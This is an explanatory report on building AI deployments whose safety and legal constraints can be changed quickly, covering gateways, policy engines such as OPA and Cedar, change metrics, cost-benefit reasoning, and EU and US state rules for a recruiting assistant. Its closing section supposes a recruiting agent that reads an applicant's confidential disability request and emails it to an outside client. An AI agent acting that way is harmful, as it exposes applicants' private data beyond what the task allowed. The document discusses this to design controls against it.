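# Designing AI deployments so that safety and legal constraints can be changed quickly

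## The parts of an AI deployment and the rules that can change under it

An AI deployment is a trained model together with the software, data and people used to run it. Examples include a chatbot on a bank's website and a coding agent inside a software company. Statutes, regulators' orders, contracts and companies' own safety policies all limit what a deployment may do, and any of these can change after launch, with anywhere from years of notice to none. How hard it is to comply with a change depends largely on how the parts around the model fit together and who controls each part.

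Several organisations often share that control. The developer trains the model, the host runs it on servers, and the deployer puts it to use. Google fills all three roles for its Gemini app. A hospital that rents a model through a cloud company deals with two other firms, and the hospital's lawyers can't direct either of them.

### One request through an assistant

Suppose an employer's recruiters screen job applicants with an assistant built on a model that the employer rents through a cloud provider. A recruiter asks the assistant to compare forty applicants and suggest a shortlist. The application, which is the program the recruiter sees, adds who is asking, for which job and in which office, then passes the request to a gateway, a service between the application and the model. Rules at the gateway can allow the request, refuse it, remove part of it or send it to a different model. Engineers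 call a place where a rule's decision takes effect an enforcement point. The gateway is a convenient one because every request to the model should go through it.

Next a safety classifier, which is a smaller model, scores the text for content in a restricted category such as weapons or self-harm. The software then puts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's task and what it should avoid, in front of the recruiter's question. Users usually cannot see these instructions. The model produces its answer using its weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training. It cannot open the applicant database itself, so if the answer requires the CVs, it outputs a tool request. Ordinary software runs the search within its own permissions and returns the results. A second classifier may then check the answer. The system writes logs throughout, and the employer, the host or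 both may keep copies of the conversation.

| Part | What a setting can change | What takes more than a setting | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Which features and notices appear, and to whom | A new review step needs programming | Deployer |
| Gateway | Blocked users, places and uses; which model answers | A rule about facts that the request does not carry needs programming | Deployer or host, each for its own gateway |
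| Safety classifiers | The score at which they block | A new category usually needs retraining of the classifier | Developer or host; a deployer can add its own |
| System prompt | Any standing instruction | Reliable obedience to it depends on the model's training | Deployer; the developer in its own consumer products |
| Model | Which version answers; length and randomness of answers | What the model can do or tends to refuse needs retraining | Developer for training; host for the versions on offer |
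| Tools | Permissions; access on or off | A new tool needs programming | Deployer, sometimes the host |
| Stored data | Retention periods and access rights | Moving data takes a migration; removing what a model learned from it generally needs retraining | Deployer and host |
| Logs | What the system records from now on | Nothing recovers a record that the system never made | Each party for its own part |

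The same constraint can often go in more than one part of a deployment, and some parts suit it better than others. Suppose the employer has to stop the assistant from ranking applicants for jobs in Colorado. A line in the system prompt takes a minute to write, but models follow such lines only most of the time. A gateway rule that refuses every request with a Colorado job code is reliable, but it also blocks harmless uses such as drafting interview invitations. Retraining the model would be the slowest and broadest option, because the developer's other customers use the same weights and would get a restriction they don't need.

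Retraining a model can also require updates to its safety documentation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and EU rules for its most advanced models, commits OpenAI to updating a model's EU safety report if further training materially changes the model's capabilities in a way that undermines the earlier risk assessment. New uses or integrations, including new tools, can also require an update if they materially raise the risk. Under the framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's frontier AI law, while OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider in the EU.

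The control plane is the part of a system that holds settings and distributes them to the machines that apply them. A separate part handles users' requests. An administrator changes a rule once, and the control plane sends the change to every gateway. Until all of them have received it, some gateways apply the new rule while others still apply the old one.

*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) uses "control plane" more broadly, for a central layer that also enforces policies, checks the exchanges between components and anchors the records of them. Its criteria include machine-readable policies, modules that engineers can replace and test separately, and versioned, reversible updates. The framework is a fair guide to what designers want from a control plane, but it is conceptual and provides no evidence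 of how quickly one works.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

The recruiting assistant runs on a hosted model. The weights stay on the developer's or a cloud company's servers, and deployers use the model over a network. Whoever runs those servers can retire a version, tighten a classifier or cut off a customer, and the change applies to later requests even if the deployer does nothing. OpenAI lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the tools it uses to monitor models after launch. Most of these tools require access to the traffic.

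When a developer releases downloadable weights (often called open weights), other people copy the files and run the model on hardware that the developer never sees. The developer can publish a corrected version or ask websites to take the old files down, but it cannot recall or disable copies that people already have. The weights retain the effects of safety training, although a capable user can weaken those effects with further training. The download does not include the developer's gateway, classifiers or logs, so a deployer who wants these has to supply them.

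Open weights partly protect a deployer, because no supplier can withdraw a model that sits on the deployer's own machines, and the deployer can run it in whichever country the law demands. The chief executive of deepset, an AI vendor with an interest in the matter, recommends open weights on roughly these grounds in TechRadar's *AI is no longer borderless*. But open weights are a serious problem for a government or developer trying to restrict a dangerous capability everywhere, because each holder of a copy has to act separately and some will not. Stolen weights would be just as hard to restrict. OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging.

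### How the rules move

A law's dates and content can change after companies have started to prepare. The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk and puts its heaviest duties, including record-keeping and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment. In mid-2026 the EU adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), as updated in October 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products.

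Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The EU's harmonised standards matter a good deal to engineers because a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and European Parliament Research describes the rest as still in development.

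Despite the postponements, new prohibitions from the Omnibus began to apply on 2 December 2026, as did a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August. A company that had heard only that the rules were postponed would have missed both. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. If she is right, the substance of the rules will be much the same in 2027, and the employer's early work on oversight and record-keeping will still be useful. The employer cannot yet know the details that the missing standards will supply.

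Rules can also differ between places. The United States has no general AI statute. Six months after President Trump warned states not to write their own AI rules, they were increasingly doing so, ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). California and Colorado both start to apply rules on automated decisions on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them.

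California and Colorado treat the recruiting assistant differently. California's rules cover only businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. They don't cover the assistant if a recruiter understands the shortlist, reviews it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to depart from it. Colorado's law has no size threshold and includes nonprofits. It covers tools that "make, guide or assist" a decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The assistant is therefore probably subject only to Colorado's law at first. If recruiters start accepting the shortlist unread, California's rules apply too, and no gateway rule would detect the change because the requests look the same as before.

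The duties also affect different parts of the system. California requires a detailed notice at or before the collection of personal data, and an opt-out or a human appeal, with an exception for some hiring tools. Colorado accepts a prominent public notice at the start but requires an explanation after an adverse decision, including the part the tool played. The notices are part of the application and are easy to change. The explanation depends on logs from the time of the decision, so the employer must decide beforehand to keep them.

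There is also little time to get this right. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objected that Colorado would issue its final rules only shortly before they took effect, and asked for twelve months. The state had offered a statement that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

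It is also uncertain whether the state rules will last. The administration has tried for a year to pre-empt them, which means having federal law displace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, a White House legislative framework in March, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July, under which a law like Colorado's would give way where it conflicts with a federal scheme. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, disputes that the president or the commission has the power to pre-empt state laws. Colorado replaced its original AI law in May, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

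The leading proposal in Congress has changed repeatedly. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the June version, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would have suspended state laws on AI development but not those on its use. The FRONTIER Act followed in July and aims to set uniform national standards, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By 19 November, Trahan was calling for a federal floor that would leave more protective state laws in place. Democrats take control of the House in January, but any bill will still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique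 Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act's exceptions preserve state rules for deployers and users, so the recruiting employer's duties in Colorado and California would probably remain if the bill passed as introduced. The bill's wording matters far more to the developer of the model.

An order can also take effect on the day it arrives, as the export-control order of June 2026 did, and some regulators can legally order a system's withdrawal. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy almost at once and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. A customer can act just as suddenly, as the Pentagon did when it removed Anthropic's Claude models. TechRadar describes defence suppliers reconsidering their reliance on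 any single AI provider after the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### Reconfigurability

Reconfigurability is how quickly, narrowly and reversibly an operator can change a deployed system's constraints without rebuilding it. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, switching off the whole recruiting assistant is quick and easy to undo, but not at all narrow.

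The idea comes from an older one in software design, modifiability. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas published *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, which compared two designs for a small program that builds an alphabetical index from lines of text. The first design had a module for each processing step (reading, shifting, sorting and printing the lines). These modules all depended on how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the storage format meant changing all of them. In the second design, one module handled storage and the others got characters from it through fixed functions, so the same change affected only that module. Parnas advised starting with a list of difficult decisions and decisions likely to change, then designing each module to hide one of them from the rest.

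A gateway that hides the choice of model from the application follows this advice, as does a policy file that hides which rules apply in which state. TechRadar reports that after *Schrems II*, the 2020 judgment that disrupted data transfers from the EU to the United States, systems that kept document retrieval separate from the model could move the model onto a company's own premises without a redesign, while tightly coupled ones needed considerable rework. The account is anecdotal and gives no company names or times, so it supports the claim that separation makes such changes easier but doesn't show how much easier.

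Parnas's method works only as well as the list of likely changes it starts from. A compliance team can draw up a decent list because it knows that dates will slip, states will disagree and suppliers may change. It also usually has weeks or months to test a new rule before it takes effect. An emergency may require a constraint that nobody listed, for example because users have just discovered a dangerous capability. Parts of the system may also be failing, and the necessary control may belong to a developer or host that the deployer cannot direct. We therefore need evidence on whether flexibility built for compliance also helps in an emergency.

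## Measuring how fast a deployment can be changed, and when preparation pays

An operator who wants to compare two deployments, or to find out whether a year of engineering has improved one, has to put numbers on "quickly, narrowly and reversibly". Speed is the easiest to measure. Time to effect runs from learning that a constraint must change to confirming that the new one holds everywhere, and it splits into six steps. Someone interprets the demand, which means working out the uses, users and places it covers. Someone with authority decides how to respond. Engineers encode the decision as a rule or setting, test it and distribute it to every machine that has to apply it. Finally, they verify that it works. If each step waits for the one before, the total is a simple sum:

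time to effect = interpret + decide + encode + test + distribute + verify

The table gives invented times for two changes to the recruiting assistant.

| Step | New state law on hiring tools | Order to stop using one named model |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | 15 days | 60 minutes |
| Decide | 4 days | 30 minutes |
| Encode | 1 day | 10 minutes |
| Test | 3 days | 20 minutes |
| Distribute | 1 hour | 60 minutes |
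| Verify | 1 day | 60 minutes |
| Total | 24 days and 1 hour | 4 hours |

Suppose the employer buys a control plane that distributes rules in one minute instead of an hour. The 59 minutes saved would be a quarter of the response time for the urgent order, but less than 0.2% of the response time for the new law. Cutting five days from the legal work would shorten the response to the law by about a fifth. Some of the work can start early, since lawyers can read draft rules and engineers can prepare for the most likely interpretations.

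PayPal's internal gateway shows how engineering can help with the steps after interpretation. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and over 100 models. Its control plane handles approvals and can activate a policy at a scheduled time. A new policy can first run in shadow mode, where the gateway logs problems but doesn't enforce the policy. The control plane then publishes policies in versioned bundles. Adding a model used to require a software release but now takes a checked change to a data file. These features don't help with interpretation itself, such as when a lawyer must decide whether a shortlist "assists" a hiring decision.

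There is little evidence from other companies, so for now most operators will have to time their own changes. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of ways to build responsible-AI requirements into working machine-learning systems. Many proposed architectures or prototypes, and few showed long-term use in production.

Engineers need to verify that a change works even when the control plane displays the new setting, because a gateway can fail without reporting an error. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) describe five gateway failures, two of which returned the normal success code and passed every standard health check. One dropped turns from conversations and the other garbled the model's instructions to tools. Pandey and Singh both work at Metriqual, a gateway company, and five cases are too few to show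 how common such failures are. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a misconfigured gateway can also substitute a different model, or hide a fallback, while returning a normal response. If the order is to stop using a particular model, engineers need to look for a hidden fallback to that model. They therefore need to send test requests that the new rule should refuse, and to check the model supplier's usage records as well as their own.

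### Precision, coverage and reversibility

A fast change can still be a bad one, so an operator needs three more measures.

A change is precise if it affects few users beyond those it needs to. The blanket rule on Colorado job codes, for example, might refuse 1,000 requests a week when only 200 of them ask for a ranking, so 20% of its refusals are necessary. A classifier that recognises ranking requests would allow most of the other 800 but would probably miss some of the 200. In an emergency, it may be sensible to use the blanket rule for an afternoon and write the narrower one afterwards.

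Coverage is the share of paths to the model that pass an enforcement point. Before a company has a gateway, each application usually has its own key for each supplier's models, and Sasidharan and colleagues describe these keys spreading with no central way to revoke them. PayPal already had hundreds of applications in production and ruled out any plan that made every team rewrite its integration. If nine of an employer's ten applications use the gateway, coverage is 90% by count, but it could be far lower by traffic if the tenth is the busiest. Coverage of tools has to be counted separately. At PayPal, the gateway controls which models an application may call, and a companion system controls which tools it may reach.

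Coverage can also change during an outage. A gateway that "fails open" lets requests through when its rule-checking service is down, while one that "fails closed" rejects them. PayPal's gateway fails closed for access and data protection and fails open for monitoring, so a monitoring fault doesn't stop anyone's work.

Reversibility is the time and effort needed to restore the earlier state, and any damage that remains afterwards. An operator can restore an old policy file in minutes if the system keeps versions, but cannot restore deleted records or a job offer that an applicant missed while the assistant was off. A common safeguard is to keep the last good version when a policy update fails to load, as PayPal's gateway does. This is sensible for routine changes, but if the failed update was an urgent restriction, the older and more permissive rule stays in force until somebody notices.

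### Turning the measures into a test

Software architects have a standard format for requirements of this kind, the quality-attribute scenario. They need one because, as *Architecting Complex, Long-Lived Scientific Software* (2023) explains, words like "scalability" and "performance" are too broad to act on by themselves. The same is true of "reconfigurability". A scenario has six parts: the source of a stimulus, the stimulus itself, the part of the system it reaches (the artifact), the conditions at the time (the environment), the system's response, and a measure of that response. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) lists a request for modification among the possible stimuli, so the format suits changes to a system as well as its daily operation.

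Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentArcEval*, adapted the method to AI agents and wrote general scenarios for eleven qualities. Their safety scenario measures, among other things, the time taken to mitigate a threat, and their adaptability scenario measures the time to adapt. They tried the method on Luna, an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Some of the resulting targets are pleasingly concrete, such as answering a previously answered query in under a second. But Luna's adaptability scenario concerns feedback on mistaken advice, and safety was not among the seven qualities that the team selected. An operator worried about changing constraints has to write its own scenario, perhaps like this one for the recruiting assistant:

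| Part | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Source | A state regulator |
| Stimulus | An order to stop ranking applicants for Colorado jobs, effective on receipt |
| Environment | A weekday afternoon, with normal traffic and one gateway not responding to the control plane |
| Artifact | The policy files, the control plane and every gateway |
| Response | The assistant refuses to rank Colorado applicants and continues its other work |
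| Measure | Within four hours, test rankings fail on every path; at most 1% of other requests fail; engineers can restore the old rule in 15 minutes |

The team can now run the scenario as a drill and record how long each step takes. It should then repeat the drill under harder conditions, such as on a Sunday night or with the model supplier unreachable.

### When preparation pays

Gateways, policy files and drills cost money before anyone knows whether they will be needed. The economic argument for them treats flexibility as a real option, the right but not the obligation to do something later with an asset such as a factory or a program. Sullivan (1996), in *Software Design*, proposed using the theory of financial options to make design decisions, treating them as irreversible investments in software of uncertain value. Later work sorted the options into types, and *Diversifying Software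 Architecture for Sustainability* (2016) lists switching, deferring and abandoning among them. A gateway gives an operator the option to switch models, and a tested off switch gives it the option to abandon one.

A simple version of the calculation needs four numbers. Let K be the cost of preparation, n the expected number of forced changes over the life of the system, R the cost of each change without preparation, and S the cost of each change with it. An unprepared operator expects to pay nR. A prepared one expects to pay K + nS. Preparation therefore pays if

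n(R − S) > K

Suppose the employer's gateway costs 250,000 dollars to build and 30,000 a year to maintain for five years, so K is 400,000. A forced change costs 300,000 without the gateway, mostly in reprogramming and retesting, and 60,000 with it. Each change then saves 240,000, and the break-even point is 400,000 / 240,000, or about 1.7 changes in five years. With one change the employer loses 160,000 by preparing, and with three it gains 320,000. If maintenance costs 60,000 a year instead, K rises to 550,000 and the break-even point to about 2.3.

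Since n is an average, it can hide a lot of risk. If the employer thinks zero changes and four changes are equally likely, n is 2 and preparation saves 80,000 on average, but there is a 50% chance that the employer spends 400,000 and gets nothing back. A firm with hundreds of AI applications could easily pass the break-even point when a firm with one would not, because R grows with every application that engineers would have to alter separately, while S hardly grows if all of them share one gateway.

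Delay usually costs something as well, because the operator either breaks the rule or suspends the service while it works. Let L be the loss per day and D the number of days that preparation saves on each change. The condition becomes

n(R − S + LD) > K

If each day of delay costs 20,000 and preparation shortens a change from fifteen days to three, the saving per change doubles to 480,000 and break-even falls to about 0.8 changes. However, the employer must estimate D realistically. If lawyers need ten of the fifteen days to interpret the demand, better engineering can save at most five, and break-even is about 1.2 changes. The employer's losses also leave out most of the harm to applicants whom the assistant ranks unlawfully, unless a fine or lawsuit makes the employer pay for it, so an employer that calculates correctly may still prepare less than the public would want.

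Specialists disagree about how far to push the analogy with finance. The valuation consultant Martha Amram rejected it outright for software in *Why Real Options Is the Wrong Approach to Software Valuation* (2004). One difficulty is that many option-pricing formulas assume a traded asset whose price reflects the risk, and no such asset exists for the risk that Colorado will change its hiring rules. The inequality above avoids this problem by comparing expected costs, but its inputs are still guesses. It is probably most useful for calculating the break-even number of changes, so that the team can debate whether that many are likely.

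### The case against building early

Many good programmers would refuse to spend the 400,000 because they follow a rule called yagni ("you aren't gonna need it"). *Yagni* (Fowler, 2015) lists the drawbacks of building for an imagined future: the work itself, the delay to more useful work, the burden of extra complexity, and the repairs when the guess is partly wrong. Fowler estimates that a speculative feature has at least a two-thirds chance of being unnecessary, citing a Microsoft analysis in which only a third of features improved their intended metrics. Those features were product improvements, so the figure is weak evidence about legal duties. But Fowler extends the argument to abstractions, which would include a gateway.

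In *The Cost YAGNI Was Never About*, Beck uses options theory to argue against building early. The argument, which Beck had an AI model write out, is that the value lies in the option to build the right structure once the need is clear, and building now uses up that option. Even a correct guess loses money, because the company pays for the structure before benefiting from it. AI that writes code for almost nothing doesn't help, since the structure still commits the company to a guess.

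Decent evidence suggests that people build more flexibility than anyone uses. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues studied the settings of thousands of customers of a commercial storage system and checked the results against two open-source programs. Up to 54.1% of the settings were rarely changed by users. Developers added settings almost seven times faster than they removed them, and between 17.3% and 48.5% of users' configuration problems involved trouble finding or setting the right one. These findings are a reason for caution about building a gateway with hundreds of switches. But rare use is a poor measure of an emergency control's value, because a good off switch would also go unused for years.

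The evidence on AI software is less direct. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined toolkits for building agents and found that version conflicts and similar problems affected over 23% of projects. In *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI models built agents with 51 such toolkits, and the cost per agent ranged from $0.60 to $3.40. So some layers are much harder to work with than others, although cost alone did not predict whether the build succeeded. The delay that gateways add at runtime also varies. PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request in a benchmark. In *GatewayBench* (2026), which tested gateways for tools, an average tool call took about 0.1 seconds through the fastest and up to 5.4 seconds through the slowest, whose tool search returned long listings on every call.

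Leaving the layer out can also create more work later. Programmers call this kind of shortcut technical debt, and they often admit to it in code comments. *PromptDebt* (2025) attributed 54.49% of such admissions in its sample to OpenAI and 12.35% to LangChain, a popular toolkit, though the shares partly reflect how many projects use each. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, examined 159 projects built around language models. Of the debt they could tie to a stage of development, 30% was in deployment and monitoring. Developers eventually removed about half of all admitted debt, but only 4.2% of the first debt in any file. If early shortcuts are almost never removed, waiting to add the layer until it is needed is a weaker plan.

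Fowler allows much of the preparation discussed here. He exempts work that makes software easier to modify, and he approves of small steps that add little complexity now and save a lot later, such as keeping error messages in a table to make them easier to translate. Keeping today's hiring rules in one file seems to be a similar step. Iasa Global, an association of IT architects, adds that concerns that affect a whole system, such as security and auditability, are costly and difficult to add piecemeal later.

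Waiting also assumes that there will be time to build. Beck's essay argues that an expensive retrofit is only a prediction. That is a good reply to an engineer who wants a data centre in a country with no relevant law, but it doesn't work for Colorado's rules, which have a start date, or for an order that takes effect immediately.

*Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026), a purely theoretical paper about start-ups, offers a useful way to sort the shortcuts. It calls a debt strategic if the company must repay it only when the product succeeds, and toxic if it harms the company in the meantime, as a compliance breach does. An employer that supports only one model supplier during a trial has taken on a mostly strategic debt, because it can drop the trial without ever having to support a second. An employer that doesn't log how the assistant treated applicants has taken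 on a toxic debt, because somebody may demand an explanation whether or not the trial succeeds.

*Distributed or Monolithic?* (2016) notes that modularity has diminishing returns, so the employer should run the calculation separately for each preparation. Logs and a tested off switch are cheap and would help with many demands. To justify the much higher cost of keeping a second model supplier on permanent standby, the employer would need a specific reason to expect to lose the first.

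## Writing legal and safety rules as code

Keeping the hiring rules in one file, separate from the application, is the basic idea of policy-as-code and one of the easier ways to prepare for rule changes. Engineers write each rule in a form that software can evaluate, keep every version, and test each change before releasing it. This can shorten the time it takes to encode, test and distribute a change, but not the time it takes to interpret the new requirement.

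Without policy-as-code, programmers write the rules into each application. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a to-do-list program in which the code for opening a list contains nested conditions about owners, readers and administrators. A programmer can easily drop a "not", an auditor has to read the code to learn who can see what, and adding a new type of user requires edits in several places. Policy-as-code replaces the conditions with one line that calls a separate program, the policy engine, to decide whether to allow the action. That line stays the same when the rules change. Many software projects already work this way. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of nine such tools across 399 GitHub repositories.

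### From request to verdict

When a recruiter asks the assistant for a ranking, a policy engine at the gateway would work like this:

1. The application sends the request with a set of attributes, which are named facts such as the recruiter's role, the task and the location of the job.
2. The gateway passes the attributes to the engine, which finds every rule whose conditions match them.
3. The engine combines the matching rules into one verdict: allow, deny or hold for human review.
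4. The gateway, as the enforcement point, carries out the verdict.
5. The engine logs the attributes, the verdict and the version of the rules that produced it.

With this log, an auditor can rerun a decision from March under the rules that applied then. The rerun would show why the engine let the assistant rank a particular applicant, but not why the model ranked her fortieth.

A verdict is reliable only if the attributes it is based on are reliable. If recruiters can mark their own requests as reviewed, a rule that requires review can't ensure that a review took place, so the "reviewed" attribute should come from the system where reviewers record their decisions.

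Separating the engine from the enforcement point also makes rules easier to change. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes this separation for organisations that share data and models. The engine checks evidence such as signatures or proof of payment, then issues a permission. The environment that guards the dataset only has to check the permission, so nobody needs to reconfigure it when the rules change. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements of it.

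### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine for rules of many kinds. Its language, Rego, derives from Datalog, which uses logical rules to draw conclusions from facts. According to OPA's *Management APIs*, an operator can run a copy of the engine next to each service that needs decisions. Each copy keeps its rules and data in memory, so it can answer without contacting a central server. The copies receive new rules in packages called bundles and report back their status and decisions. Each entry in OPA's *decision logs* has its own identifier and the revision of the rules in use, so a team can see whether a gateway has applied the new version. According to OPA's blog, the project has since added Regal, a tool that checks Rego files for likely mistakes, and a control plane that builds bundles from a version-controlled repository.

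Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is narrower and deals only with authorisation, meaning who may do what to which resource. Every policy either permits or forbids something. The engine denies any request that no policy permits, and one matching "forbid" overrides all matching "permits", whatever their order. An engineer can therefore add an urgent restriction as a single "forbid" without first reading hundreds of existing permissions.

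Cedar's designers also left out features, such as general loops, that make programs hard to analyse. As a result, a tool can translate a set of policies into a logical formula, and a solver can check properties of the policies for every possible request instead of a sample. For example, it can check whether two sets of policies always give the same verdict. In the to-do-list program, one policy lets every user create lists and view the lists they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. Suppose an engineer merges the two into a single policy that excludes interns. The mistake is easy to miss, but the solver finds it by producing a counterexample, an intern who could view his own lists before and now can't. Ordinary tests would catch this only if somebody had thought to include that case. Cutler and colleagues report that encoding and solving such a check took 75 milliseconds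 on average.

The employer could use the same method to prove that its rules never allow a ranking for a Colorado job unless the review attribute is "approved". The proof would cover only the attributes, so if the application labeled an unapproved ranking as a summary, the request would get through even though the proof was correct.

Cedar's developers have also proved properties of its engine. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how they used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to show that a "forbid" policy always overrides a "permit" policy, that requests are denied by default, and that the engine can safely skip policies irrelevant to a request. The proofs apply to a model of Cedar, not the code that customers run, so the developers compare the two on large numbers of random inputs. This testing had found nearly two dozen bugs by 2024.

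Speed is a poor reason to choose one engine over the other. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications. But in *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) recorded a mean of 1.9 milliseconds for OPA and 8.6 for Cedar, though they caution that the set-ups are not strictly comparable. Both times are much shorter than the 1.3 seconds a language model took on the same cases.

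### A hiring rule from draft to release

Suppose the employer's lawyers decide that no recruiter may receive a ranking for a Colorado job until a trained reviewer has approved it. This is the company's own cautious rule, not a quotation from the statute. An engineer writes it like this:

```
rule colorado-ranking, version 1
  if    task is "rank"
  and   job.state is "Colorado"
  and   review.approved is false
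  then  hold for human review
```

A general rule allows recruiters' other requests. A few weeks later the lawyers ask for two changes. Colorado's law covers tools that "assist" a decision, so they want the rule to cover scores and shortlists too, and they want it to cover remote jobs that people in Colorado can apply for. While making the changes, the engineer notices a mistake in version 1. If the application sends no review attribute at all, "is false" doesn't match and the ranking goes through. Version 2 treats a missing status as unapproved:

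```
rule colorado-ranking, version 2
  if    task is "rank", "score" or "shortlist"
  and   job.locations includes "Colorado"
  and   review.status is not "approved"
  then  hold for human review
```

Only three lines have changed, which says little about the effect on recruiters. The team therefore runs both versions on last month's 20,000 requests and compares the verdicts. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call this comparison a "decision diff" and recommend it before any release. The numbers here are invented:

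| Version 1 | Version 2 | Requests | What the team finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 300 | Rankings for jobs in Colorado, as intended |
| Allow | Hold | 160 | 145 are correct; 15 only schedule interviews with people already on a shortlist |
| Hold | Allow | 0 | No request has lost its protection |
| Allow | Allow | 19,540 | A sample contains no missed rankings |

The 15 errors occur because the application labels interview scheduling as "shortlist". The engineer corrects the label and reruns the comparison. This kind of test can use only facts that the system recorded at the time or that the team can look up elsewhere. If nobody logged whether the recruiter opened the applications before asking for a ranking, the team can't use last month's requests to test a later rule that depends on it.

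Next, the team runs version 2 in shadow mode on live traffic. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) recommends this stage because a new rule can interact badly with existing ones. A second person then approves the change. The control plane sends it to one gateway before the others, since a faulty policy file can bring down the service. Finally, the team checks the logs for the new revision at every gateway and sends test requests that version 2 should hold.

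It is uncertain how long such changes take, and some published times are suspiciously short. An article from Platform Engineering describes a team that responded to a change in New Mexico law by updating one OPA policy in 90 minutes, which updated 12 AI applications at once. The article doesn't identify the team or the law, or specify whether the 90 minutes included legal advice or testing. It also estimates savings of 400 engineering hours and $180,000, or $450 an hour, which seems high. The story is best treated as an anecdote. One edit could well have reached all 12 applications, because shared engines exist for that purpose. But the 90 minutes probably covers only the edit and its release, not the whole process from a new law to confirmed compliance.

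### When two jurisdictions disagree

Now suppose the employer advertises a remote job that is open to people in Colorado and in another state, State B, which bans software from ranking applicants at all:

```
rule state-b-ranking, version 1
  if    task is "rank", "score" or "shortlist"
  and   job.locations includes "State B"
  then  deny
```

Both rules match the request. The Colorado rule holds it for review and the State B rule denies it. If denial outranks review and review outranks permission, the engine denies the request and the employer complies with both rules. But recruiters then lose the ranking for all of the job's applicants, including those in Colorado, unless engineers change the application to handle each state's applicants separately.

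Other conflicts are harder to detect. Suppose State B replaces its ban with a human review requirement but forbids the reviewer to see applicants' names, while the Colorado rule requires the reviewer to see the complete application. No review can satisfy both rules, but the engine would still return "hold" for each, because the conflict is about what happens during the review. A lawyer has to notice the problem and perhaps add a rule that denies rankings for jobs open in both states.

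Refusing requests doesn't resolve a conflict between rules that impose opposite duties. If one state requires the employer to keep ranking records for three years and another requires it to delete them after one year, the employer still has to decide what to do with the records it already holds. An order of precedence can resolve a conflict between a permission and a prohibition, but in this case the employer needs legal advice or separate records for each state.

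In *Ontological Knowledge Blocks*, Sharma and Kunkel (2026) tested a way of switching between jurisdictions' rules without changing the application. Their software checks the record of each AI decision against a selected profile, a set of machine-readable obligations. In their example, an AI system divides computing time between research groups. A decision recorded without an explanation passed the US and Chinese profiles but failed the EU profile.

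The software combines profiles by applying all of their checks. If two profiles made incompatible demands, every decision would fail, which would at least expose the conflict. The evidence is limited to 24 runs on handmade cases, and the profiles are simplified illustrations of each jurisdiction's rules. The experiment therefore supports the claim that switching profiles works technically, but it doesn't show that a profile can represent EU law.

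### Rules for agents that act in several steps

The rules described so far each judge one request at a time. But an AI agent may take dozens of steps on a single task, and individually harmless steps can be harmful together. For instance, a recruiting agent may need permission to read applicants' requests for disability adjustments and to email outside clients. Ordinary access control would allow both actions, so the agent could read a confidential request and then include it in an email to a client.

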